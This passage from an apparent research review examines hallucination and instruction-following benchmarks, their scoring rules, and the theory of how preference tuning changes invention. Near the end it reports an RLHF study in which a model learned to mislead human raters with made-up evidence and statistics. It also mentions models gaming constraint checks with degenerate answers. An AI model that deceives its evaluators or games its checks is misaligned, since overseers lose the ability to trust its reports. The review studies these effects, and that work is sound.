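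FACTS Grounding has a filter meant to disqualify evasive answers before scoring. It removes an answer only if all three judges agree that the answer does not address the request. This lowered scores by 1% to 5%, but the filter probably misses most evasive answers. In a trial on 450 labelled answers, each judge alone appears to have missed between 63% and 81% of the unresponsive ones. The results table does not label the class these rates refer to, but if they were error rates on responsive answers, the judges would have rejected most of the good answers, which does not fit such a small drop in scores. Because all three judges must agree, the filter can catch no more of the unresponsive answers than the weakest judge does, about 19%.

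A better remedy is to write down in advance what an answer has to contain. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) does this in a companion test with questions about images. For each question, a person lists the essential facts, and an answer passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. This takes a lot of human work for each question, and the judge is still unreliable. Human annotators confirmed only about 63% of the contradictions it flagged.

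Cheng and colleagues also released a second version of FACTS Grounding with improved judges. The best score on it in December 2025 was 74.2%, compared with 83.6% on the first version at the start of that year. The two published tables have no model in common, so we can't tell exactly how much of the drop comes from the judges, though stricter judging seems a likelier cause than worse models. Either way, the top scores were still far enough below full marks for the benchmark to separate the best models.

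### Checking answers that have no source

When the user supplies no text, the checker needs an outside reference. In *FActScore* (2023), Min, Krishna and colleagues ask models for short biographies, split each one into single facts and check them against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. Suppose a model writes that Marie Curie was a physicist, was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes and died in 1935. She died in 1934, so Wikipedia supports three of the four facts and the biography scores 75%.

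Under an all-or-nothing rule like the one in FACTS Grounding, the same biography would fail. The InstructGPT labels worked the same way, so longer answers may explain part of that model's higher hallucination rate. If a study also reports errors per sentence, readers can tell whether a preference-tuned model invents facts more often or just writes longer answers.

Scoring by the share of correct facts also has a weakness, because a model can raise its score by padding. If the model adds four more true but obvious facts about Curie, seven of eight are right and the score rises to 87.5%, although the wrong date is still there. A biography with only one safe fact gets 100%. FActScore leaves out cases where a model declines to answer, so a model can also raise its score by writing only about famous people. A true fact that Wikipedia doesn't mention counts against the model. Zhang and colleagues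 defend a similar rule, treating all unverifiable content as hallucination because this gives a clear standard, though they concede that the issue is complex.

Short questions avoid most of these problems. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Karina and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, each with one answer that should be beyond dispute. A grading model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The replies need no padding, and there is little room for argument about what they claim. But the researchers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, so a model's error rate on them is much higher than on the questions people usually ask. Cheng and colleagues similarly built their 2,104-question memory test from questions that were hard for a set of openly available models. It is also unclear how far a model's behavior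 on one-line answers carries over to a page of advice.

*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to ordinary use, with 950 multi-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. It checks the model's claims against the sources the model cites. A claim counts as a hallucination if the cited source, such as a court case, doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim.

*HalluHard*, released in February 2026, tests models in conversations, where an error early on can carry over into later answers. Tests made of single questions cannot measure this. A true statement with a bad reference also fails, so the hallucination rate can be higher than the share of false statements. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, hallucinated in more than 30% of cases with web search and 60% without it.

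### How two scores can rank the same models in opposite orders

A model that does not know an answer can guess or decline. The benchmark that tests this choice most directly is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 hard questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The model has no search tool, and is told that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer.

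A grading model sorts the replies into four groups. One question asks for the energy content of a fuel to one decimal place, and the answer is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted. If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of replies in those groups, in that order, the three published scores are

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

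$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

These are still the definitions in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version launched in October 2026, although the net score used to be called the Omniscience Index. Here is how four imaginary models would do on 100 questions, with no partially correct answers:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
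|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| B | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45% | 9% | 40 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| D | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% | 90% | 62 |

Model A scores higher than model B on accuracy but far worse on hallucination rate. A gives slightly more correct answers, through either more knowledge or luck, but it also guesses nearly every time it lacks the answer. If preference tuning turned B into A, a developer who measured only accuracy would record a small improvement, even though the number of false statements had risen from 5 to 45.

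The hallucination rate covers only the questions a model failed to get right. A's 90% means that it gave a wrong answer to 45 of the 50 questions it failed to get right, not that 90 of its 100 answers are false. D has the same rate with fewer than half as many wrong answers because it knows more, which leaves fewer questions to get wrong. The rate can also rise when a model learns something. If B learned the answers to ten questions it had declined, it would still have 5 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 5 in 55 (9%) to 5 in 45 (11%).

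C has the opposite fault. Its hallucination rate is perfect, but it is useless. Its net score of 0 would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, because only three scored above zero. They consider the case rare, since every real model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. Still, in June 2026 MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' list, at 1%, although it is tiny by current standards and unlikely to be able to answer many of the questions correctly.

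The net score sets an explicit threshold for when guessing is worthwhile. A model that is right with probability $q$ gains $q$ points on average from a guess and loses $1-q$, so guessing raises its expected score only if $q$ is above one half. In medicine, a wrong answer may do far more harm than a missing one, so a larger penalty would make sense. With a penalty of 4 points for each wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only if $q$ were above 80%.

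Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* combines the measures differently, with a 10% weight in the company's overall index for accuracy and a 5% weight for 100% minus the hallucination rate. Model A, which answers half of the questions correctly and 45 wrongly, would contribute 5.5 points to the index, and model C, which answers none, would contribute 5.0.

A different model currently leads on each of the three scores. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, but its hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' own list was 11%, compared with 4% for another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) describes Carbon as the model least likely to hallucinate, which confuses the two scores.

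Scores from different dates also need to be compared with care, because both the questions and the grading have changed. For version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, and added new ones. As a result, most models score lower than before, even though the models themselves have not changed. The company has also replaced the grading model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores overall when it updated the grading of several tests, including this one, in August 2026. A comparison between an SFT model and its preference-tuned version avoids these effects only if the same grader marks both on the same questions.

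AA-Omniscience also doesn't test how models use supplied text. A model could decline to answer when it doesn't know a fact and still add names that weren't in the source to a meeting note. And because the benchmark's prompt includes an instruction that declining is better than being wrong, the results may not show what a model does when a user asks a question without that instruction.

### Programs that check constraints

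IFEval, the benchmark from Zhou and colleagues, has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints drawn from 25 checkable types. A short program for each type checks the answer and returns pass or fail. For "write in more than 400 words" it counts words, and for "mention the keyword of AI at least 3 times" it counts occurrences. Checking an answer this way gives the same result every time, takes almost no compute and does not depend on anyone's opinion.

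In strict scoring, the program checks the answer exactly as the model wrote it, which is why a correct postscript in bold type failed. Loose scoring also checks altered copies of the answer, with the marks for bold and italics removed, or without the first or last line, and the constraint passes if any version passes. If a user asks for the whole reply in JSON, a data format, and the model writes "Sure, here it is:" on a line above otherwise perfect JSON, the reply fails strict scoring but passes loose scoring.

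Whether strict or loose scoring is fairer depends on how the reply is used. A person would hardly mind an extra introductory line, but a program expecting JSON would stop with an error. Loose scoring can also miss a real failure, such as an answer that exceeds its word limit only because of that line.

Separately, a researcher can count constraints or prompts. The per-instruction score is the share of all constraints that the model met. The per-prompt score is the share of prompts in which it met every constraint. If a prompt has three constraints, the model meets each one 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, it meets all three in

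$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

or about 73% of cases. Real failures may not be independent. If the model always failed the three together, the figure would be 90%, and if no two failures ever fell on the same prompt it would be 70%. A user who needs all three constraints met should look at the per-prompt score. To find out which constraints a training method helps with, a researcher needs the per-instruction results, broken down by type.

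IFEval can be scored strictly or loosely, and by constraint or by prompt, which gives four possible scores, and papers differ in which they report. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* reports all four. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports only the strict scores. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) reports the average of the four. IFEval scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable, even for the same model.

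An answer can pass IFEval without being true, relevant or even readable. Writing "AI" three times satisfies the keyword constraint, repeating any word 401 times satisfies the length constraint, and a one-word reply satisfies any upper limit on length. Models do not normally answer like this, but a model rewarded in training only for passing the checks might start to do so. Most benchmarks of this kind also focus on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro*. An extension, M-IFEval, adds rules for French, Japanese and Spanish, but checkable constraints specific to Chinese have had little attention.

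A model that scores well on IFEval may have learned only these 25 types of constraint, since developers know the list and can generate as many practice prompts from it as they like. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025) tests this with IFBench, which has about 300 prompts and 58 types of constraint that differ from the familiar ones. Most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints, doing well on types they had probably practised and worse on new ones. A rise in IFEval scores after training is therefore weak evidence that a model will follow unfamiliar constraints.

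The IFBench paper acknowledges that its constraints can seem contrived, because it uses only those that a program can check, and many real constraints can't be checked that way. The paper called the benchmark challenging in July 2025, but Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its index in June 2026 because the benchmark no longer separated the strongest models well enough. Such a benchmark can still be useful for studying training, because experiments that compare an SFT model with its preference-tuned version often use small models, which may still have a lot of room to improve.

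*Inverse IFEval* (2025) tests models on instructions that go against conventions they pick up in training. This is especially relevant to preference tuning. If raters usually prefer tidy lists, a model may add bullets even when a user has asked for plain paragraphs, and a benchmark made up mostly of requests for lists would count that habit as following instructions.

### Constraints that need a judge

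FollowBench and InFoBench use model judges, so they can include constraints such as being polite or suiting a ten-year-old. FollowBench covers constraints on content, situation, style and format, and also tests whether a model follows a pattern set by examples. It adds constraints to a simple instruction over five levels of difficulty to find the level at which a model begins to fail. The library secretary's request would be fairly easy on this scale because it has only one constraint on format and one on content.

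InFoBench breaks each instruction into separate requirements, each written as a yes-or-no question for the judge. According to *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark, InFoBench has 500 instructions and 2,250 requirements, or four to five per instruction. *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the instructions span 72 subject areas and include numerical limits and rules about style and content. For the secretary's request, the questions might be whether the answer has exactly three bullet points, whether it summarises the note, and whether every person it names appears there. These questions are easier to judge than a single question about overall quality, and they show which requirements the answer missed.

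As with IFEval, the share of requirements met is higher than the share of instructions fully met. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would fully satisfy 66% of instructions with four requirements and 59% of those with five.

Zhou and colleagues designed IFEval to check responses with programs, partly because a model judge may be biased and is limited by its own abilities. The choice of judge also affects comparisons between papers. *Self-play with Execution Feedback* scored FollowBench with judges such as GPT-4, while *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* used the smaller GPT-4o-mini, so their scores might differ because of the judge alone. ComplexBench, with 1,150 instructions, combines the two methods, using fixed rules for some constraints and GPT-4 for others.

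*LIFT* distinguishes scoped constraints, which apply to only part of an answer (e.g. "name the person responsible in the second bullet"), from the global constraints in other benchmarks, which apply to the whole answer. It also tests whether an answer includes particular content, but this doesn't test whether the answer invents anything. A summary could include every item on the judge's list, and so pass every question, while also naming an invented person, such as Helen Marsh.

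### Longer conversations and standing instructions

Most of these benchmarks give the model one message and grade one reply. In deployed assistants, constraints often come from earlier in the conversation or from the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's first message. *MultiChallenge* (2025) tests, among other things, whether a model still obeys an opening instruction several turns later. *AdvancedIF* (2025) has more than 1,600 prompts with expert-written lists of requirements, and covers complex single requests, constraints carried over from earlier turns, and system prompts. Both rely on language models to judge the replies.

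The number of constraints per prompt has also grown. MOSAIC, a 2026 set of 4,000 generated prompts, includes up to 20 constraints in each. A model that met each of 20 constraints 90% of the time, independently, would meet all of them in 12% of cases. A company's system prompt may well contain 20 constraints, though few users give that many at once.

FACTS Grounding also tests standing instructions in a narrow way, because every prompt includes the instruction to use only the document. One of its public examples also asks for headed sections with exactly three bullet points in each. The grounding score depends on whether the document supports the claims, so an answer with four accurate bullets in a section would probably pass. IFEval checks whether an answer follows format instructions like this one, but not whether its claims are accurate.

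Grading an answer against a list of requirements can miss invented details even when the task comes with a source. In Artificial Analysis' version of GDP.pdf, a benchmark on long professional documents, the judge receives the task, the answer and one requirement at a time, but not the document. The judge is therefore unlikely to detect an invented detail that no requirement covers.

The company handles this differently in a test of legal work that it built with Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of requirements, and a separate check compares it with the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every requirement. This scoring suits a law firm that wants to know how often it could use the work, but it is less suited to studying preference tuning because it combines hallucinations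 and missed requirements in a single score.

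## Theory: why rewarding preferred answers can reduce or increase invention

In a 2023 talk, John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and co-author of the InstructGPT study, argued that imitating human answers can teach a model to hallucinate and that reinforcement learning can help correct this. In OpenAI's earlier tests on closed-domain tasks, however, the model trained only on example answers invented less than InstructGPT. The argument and the result can both be right, because Schulman's main examples were facts that a model has to recall from training, and a reward reduces invention only if invented answers score lower than the alternatives.

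### Imitating answers that the model does not know

The Decoder reported the talk with two examples. In the first, the fine-tuning data contain the question "What is the genre of Star Wars?" and the answer "Sci-Fi". The base model almost certainly learned this from raw text, so the example only teaches it to answer with what it already knows. In the second, the data contain a question asking for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, with the answer "Solo", and the film never appeared in the raw text. The answer is correct, but the model has no way of working it out, so the example teaches it to produce a film title when it doesn't know one.

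Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describes two possible results of fine-tuning a model on an answer it doesn't know. The model may memorise that one question and answer, which is harmless but of little use. Or it may generalise, as the developer wants from fine-tuning, and so learn to make things up. The developer can't remove the harmful examples, because nobody has a list of what the model knows. Copying a stronger model's answers has the same problem, since the stronger model probably knows different facts.

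Leo Gao of OpenAI had described a more general version in December 2021, in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (behaviour cloning means training on demonstrations). A model that imitates people also imitates how often they admit to not knowing something. Suppose the people who write the example answers can answer 95 of 100 questions and decline the other five. A model that knows only 60 of the answers but declines just as often will guess at 35. Gao describes the model as in effect guessing the missing information and then acting as confidently as a person who had it.

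Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so a made-up film title can get a low score and become less probable. In Schulman's view, example answers can show the model how to express uncertainty or challenge a false premise, and rewards can then teach it when to do so. Goldberg adds that the examples may be necessary, because training can't reward "I don't know" if the model never produces it.

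One of two objections in the comments under Goldberg's note was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's parameters, so it could teach the model the missing fact, much as training on raw text would. That is Goldberg's memorising case, and theory alone doesn't settle how often it happens compared with the harmful case.

The other objection was that the InstructGPT results contradict Goldberg's argument. They don't quite contradict it, but they don't support it either, because the labellers judged hallucination on closed-domain tasks and the argument is about questions without a supplied text. Another commenter replied that the study's charts show the SFT model ahead only at 175 billion parameters, and by a modest margin. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's pooled hallucination rates of 7.8% and 17.2%. If the three model sizes count equally and the SFT model led at only one of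 them, its lead there must have been at least 28 percentage points.

### Whether a model can tell what it knows

The case for reinforcement learning depends on the model having some internal signal of whether it can answer a question correctly. Suppose a model would answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and guess wrong on the other 40. Without such a signal, a penalty for wrong answers can only make it decline at random. If it declined half the questions, it would give about 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 40% of its answers would still be wrong. With a perfect signal, it could give all 60 right answers and no wrong ones.

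Schulman claimed only that models seem able to estimate this for simple questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite earlier research in which models' internal activity and their replies to questions about their own answers helped predict whether those answers were right. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, a finished assistant, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The differing dates showed that the model was guessing, but its training had not led it to decline.

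Longer answers are harder to judge because, as Schulman pointed out, they usually mix right and wrong statements. In an extreme case, the only fault might be one error in 100 lines of code. A rater comparing two such answers may lack the information to check them, and the choice doesn't show how much better the winner was. Schulman said RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right".

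### What the reward does to the model's probabilities

The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which shows when this kind of training increases invention. For a single prompt, that objective is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

with the same symbols as before. To make it as large as possible, multiply each answer's starting probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ by $\exp(r(y)/\beta)$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1:

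$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

To see that this is the best solution, take logarithms, which gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into the objective turns it into

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only optimum.

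For any two answers $a$ and $b$, the total $Z$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \cdot \exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

Suppose a model can give the library secretary only two answers, a faithful summary and an invented answer that names Helen Marsh, and that it initially gives the invented answer 7.8% of the time. The odds of the invented answer are 0.078 to 0.922, or 0.085. If the invented answer's reward is higher by $0.9\beta$, training multiplies these odds by $\exp(0.9)$, or 2.46, and the answer's probability rises to 17.2%. If the faithful answer's reward is higher by the same amount, the probability of the invented answer falls to 3.3%.

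The starting and final figures here match OpenAI's rates for the SFT model and InstructGPT, but the calculation only illustrates a mechanism and does not estimate the results of any study. Real models can produce a vast number of answers, training stops before it reaches the optimum, and InstructGPT did not start from the SFT model that OpenAI rated.

Still, the example shows that a small preference is enough. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the necessary gap is 0.09 points, and under the Bradley–Terry model a rater with that preference would choose the invented answer only 52% of the time. The rater need not like invention, because an answer that gains $1.5\beta$ for looking more complete and loses $0.6\beta$ for the unsupported name is still $0.9\beta$ ahead.

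The formula also supports Goldberg's point about abstention. If the starting model says "I don't know" once in 10,000 attempts, the reward for that answer has to exceed that of every other answer by about $9.2\beta$ for it to appear half the time. If the model starts by saying it once in ten attempts, a margin of about $2.2\beta$ is enough. A modest reward for declining may therefore have almost no effect if the example answers never included "I don't know".

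Gao thought that reinforcement learning encourages calibration, because an overconfident model earns less reward, but that a learned reward also lets the model exploit the reward's mistakes. A model trained in two stages could be miscalibrated, exploit these mistakes, do both or do neither, depending on how far the second stage goes. Because the penalty treats all changes alike, he thought that adjusting $\beta$ probably wouldn't be enough, and suggested looking for a penalty that is small for changes that fix calibration and large for other changes.

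### Why the base model invents in the first place

These formulas take the starting model's errors as given. Kalai and colleagues explain why a base model would make errors even if its training text contained none. Their proof links generating text to judging whether a statement is valid, which seems easier.

Divide all plausible statements into a set $V$ of valid ones and a set $E$ of errors, and write $|V|$ and $|E|$ for how many each contains. Half the items in the judging test come from the training text, which the proof assumes is all valid, and half are errors picked at random. A language model can take this test if the researcher counts a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Let $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ be the share of items it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ the probability that it generates an error. Then

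$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model produces statements from its "valid" group and how often the training distribution does.

The model can fail the test in two ways, and both imply errors in its writing. First, it may accept false statements. Each of these has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the share of all errors that the model accepts can't exceed its probability of generating one of those accepted errors. Second, it may reject statements from the training text because it gave them low probabilities. Apart from the gap $\delta$, it then generates low-probability statements as often as the training distribution does. Valid statements below the threshold account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the probability, and the rest are errors. The factor of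 2 appears because each kind of item makes up half the test.

A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is only about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of the test, its error rate must be at least 19.5% minus $\delta$. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound only because its $\delta$ is very large. Training on raw text tends to make $\delta$ small, because if the total probability of the "valid" group were too high or too low, rescaling it would improve the model's predictions.

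Birthdays also have no pattern that would let a model work out one it hasn't seen. For this case, the paper derives a minimum error rate from the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If that share is 20%, the paper's main result implies that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from an estimate by Alan Turing, published by I. J. Good in 1953. The supplement to the later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), explains that the share of a sample that occurs only once estimates the chance that the next example will be new.

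The full theorem has correction terms that are missing from the headline result, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ training examples. Before subtracting $\delta$, this term and the 0.5% term reduce the guaranteed 20% to about 8% with a million examples and to 18% with 100 million. The rule of thumb is therefore reliable only for very large collections of facts.

The definition of hallucination in such a proof is open to question. *Innovation* (2026) notes that under the earlier framework of Kalai and Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement absent from Wikipedia. Even a true statement would count if it were new. The 2025 paper adds prompts and "I don't know" responses, and counts only plausible falsehoods as errors.

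Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is not inevitable, as some writers have concluded it is. They describe a system that would make no errors because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise answers "I don't know". OpenAI's post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, makes the same point. The lower bound on errors applies to any base model, but it constrains the error rate only while $\delta$ is small. Later training can make $\delta$ larger, so preference tuning could reduce errors below the base model's minimum.

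### Calibration before and after tuning

OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gave an early, much-cited example of this change in calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's confidence closely matched how often it was right, but the match was clearly worse after post-training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper he wrote with Kalai, Vempala (2025) takes this as a sign that post-training reduces both hallucination and calibration.

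The loss of calibration doesn't by itself show that hallucination fell. Suppose a base model gives one of two options a probability of 60%, and that option is right 60% of the time on such questions. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives the option an average advantage of 0.2. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the optimum formula raises its probability to 92%, but it is still right only 60% of the time. The tuned model is more accurate because it picks the better option more often, but it is now much more confident than its accuracy justifies. If "I don't know" had been available and well rewarded, calibration and the number of wrong answers might both have fallen.

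The GPT-4 test also compared a base model with a finished one, so it can't show how much of the change came from preference tuning. The model only had to choose the letter of an answer, which is very different from deciding whether to name a person in a summary.

More recent evidence tests whether finished models decline to answer when they should, which matters more to users. On AA-Omniscience, most models guessed too often in 2025, but by October 2026 Gemini 4 Argon rarely guessed when it lacked the answer, so poor abstention was not a permanent result of post-training. But these results compare finished products from different companies, and they don't show which training stage made the difference or whether the newer models' internal probabilities are better calibrated.

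### When a guess earns more than declining

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists largely because of how developers grade models. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, including IFEval. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to score answers from 1 to 10, but its grading guide suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about accuracy scores in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

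They propose that each question should state a confidence threshold $t$ and a matching penalty. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, a guess earns on average

$$q - (1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when $q(1-t) > (1-q)t$, which simplifies to $q > t$. So the model should answer exactly when its confidence is above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% (the rule behind AA-Omniscience's net score), 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for 75%, but a 2-point penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

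Kalai and colleagues accept that an ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but consider this impractical for general benchmarks. They argue that a stated threshold is fair even if somewhat arbitrary, because the same model can do best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the problem, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

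This argument is about benchmark scores, which differ from preference rewards. It applies directly to RLVR when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and less directly when a developer chooses between preference-tuned models by their accuracy. The paper lists RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucination, especially of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and cites the InstructGPT study for RLHF. However, the clearest reduction in that study was relative to the base model.

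The same arithmetic shows what happens when raters miss errors. Suppose raters apply the 75% rule, taking 3 points off for a wrong answer, but notice only half the wrong answers and give the others the full point. A wrong answer then loses 1 point on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% confident. If they notice only a quarter, a wrong answer averages 0 points, the same as "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score, just as it does under right-or-wrong grading.

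### When the answer is in the supplied text

Most of this reasoning is about recalled facts, and only some of it applies to tasks like the secretary's summary. Goldberg restricts his argument to questions that a model must answer from its own knowledge, and considers supervised training very effective when the answer should come from a supplied text. If the person writing the example answer uses only facts in the note, the model does not have to guess any.

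A mismatch can still arise if the writer uses information that isn't in the note. A committee member writing example summaries might add that Helen Marsh runs the book sale, because she does so every year. Training on that example may teach the model to name people whom other notes don't mention. Gao says that giving the model all the information the human has would solve the problem in theory, but that people leave too much implicit for this to be practical. It is more practical for closed-domain tasks, since a developer can reject example answers with details that aren't in the text.

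The theorem about generation and judging also covers prompts, which can contain whole documents. But the argument from facts seen only once doesn't apply when the needed fact is in the prompt. Errors must then have another cause, such as a model that processes its input poorly. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the letter D in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, although the word was in the prompt. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Using a more capable model helped here, and was a better remedy than teaching DeepSeek-V3 to say "I don't know" would have been.

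A rater can also check a summary against the note, so rewards for faithfulness should be more reliable than rewards for recalled facts, at least if the text is short. Goldberg suggests that models could automate similar checks by testing whether one text contains facts missing from another. He meant comparing a model's answer with a human one, but comparing a summary with its source would also catch the unsupported name "Helen Marsh". A reward based on this check would favour the faithful summary, and under the optimum formula, tuning would then make invention rarer. Rewarding overall preference doesn't guarantee this, because completeness or style can outweigh an unsupported name. For closed-domain tasks, the knowledge-mismatch argument therefore gives little reason to expect an improvement from preference tuning, and the outcome depends mainly on which answers the reward favours.

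## Studies of raters and reward models: what gets rewarded

Preference tuning can discourage a fault only if the fault affects which answer the judge prefers. For example, if a summary of the library note names Helen Marsh, whom the note doesn't mention, a rater who misses the error won't mark the summary down for it. Studies of human raters show that they overlook many errors of this kind, especially in confident writing. It is therefore plausible that preference tuning improves constraint-following more than faithfulness, but there is much less evidence on how reliably raters catch a broken format or word limit.

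### What raters overlook

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports a study in which one group of online workers scored 900 answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they liked, and a separate group checked the same answers for ten kinds of error. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by language models and some by people. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreported source text lowered it much less. Raters may also mark down abstentions such as "the note doesn't say", for the same reason they dislike refusals.

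In a second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write in different styles, such as cautious or assertive, and collected 1,500 answers. Raters again checked for errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which each group reported an error.

| Style | Factual errors (raters / researchers) | Misreported source (raters / researchers) | Format or length errors (raters / researchers) |
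|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% / 12.5% | 8.5% / 14.6% | 9.0% / 4.2% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% / 20.3% | 5.0% / 15.2% | 3.2% / 0.0% |
| Assertive | 2.2% / 24.6% | 2.6% / 19.3% | 2.0% / 0.0% |

Even if every error the raters reported was real, they caught only about a fifth of the factual errors in ordinary answers and a tenth of those in assertive ones. On the same assumption, they caught about a third of the misreports of source text in ordinary answers and an eighth in assertive ones. As the style became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the raters found fewer.

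The researchers' percentages are rough. They are consistent with counts from only 50 to 60 answers per style (20.3% is 12 out of 59, for example), and Hosking and colleagues accept that their own labels are not strictly unbiased. But the gaps are large, and the raters had the means to find the errors. They were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, and the summary prompts included the whole article. Raters were asked whether an answer misrepresented or changed information from the source, so some may not have counted pure additions like Helen Marsh.

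Raters also gave higher overall scores to more assertive answers, with a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may sound more assertive, so the correlation doesn't prove that an assertive tone raised the scores. Llama 2 13B Chat, the only model in the study trained with full RLHF, was more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. The models also differed in many other ways, so this is at most weak evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive.

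### Raters before and after RLHF

If raters miss errors in confident writing, a model trained on their judgements might become more convincing without becoming more accurate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this by having people judge a model's answers before and after PPO. In one task, a small Llama 2 model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could run it.

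| Task and source of reward | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Passage; people's judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage; general chat preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming; passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the model's answers, but the share that were correct hardly increased. The model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. The earlier inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and raters found the later ones more convincing. In one case the tuned model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up statistics, and a rater cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

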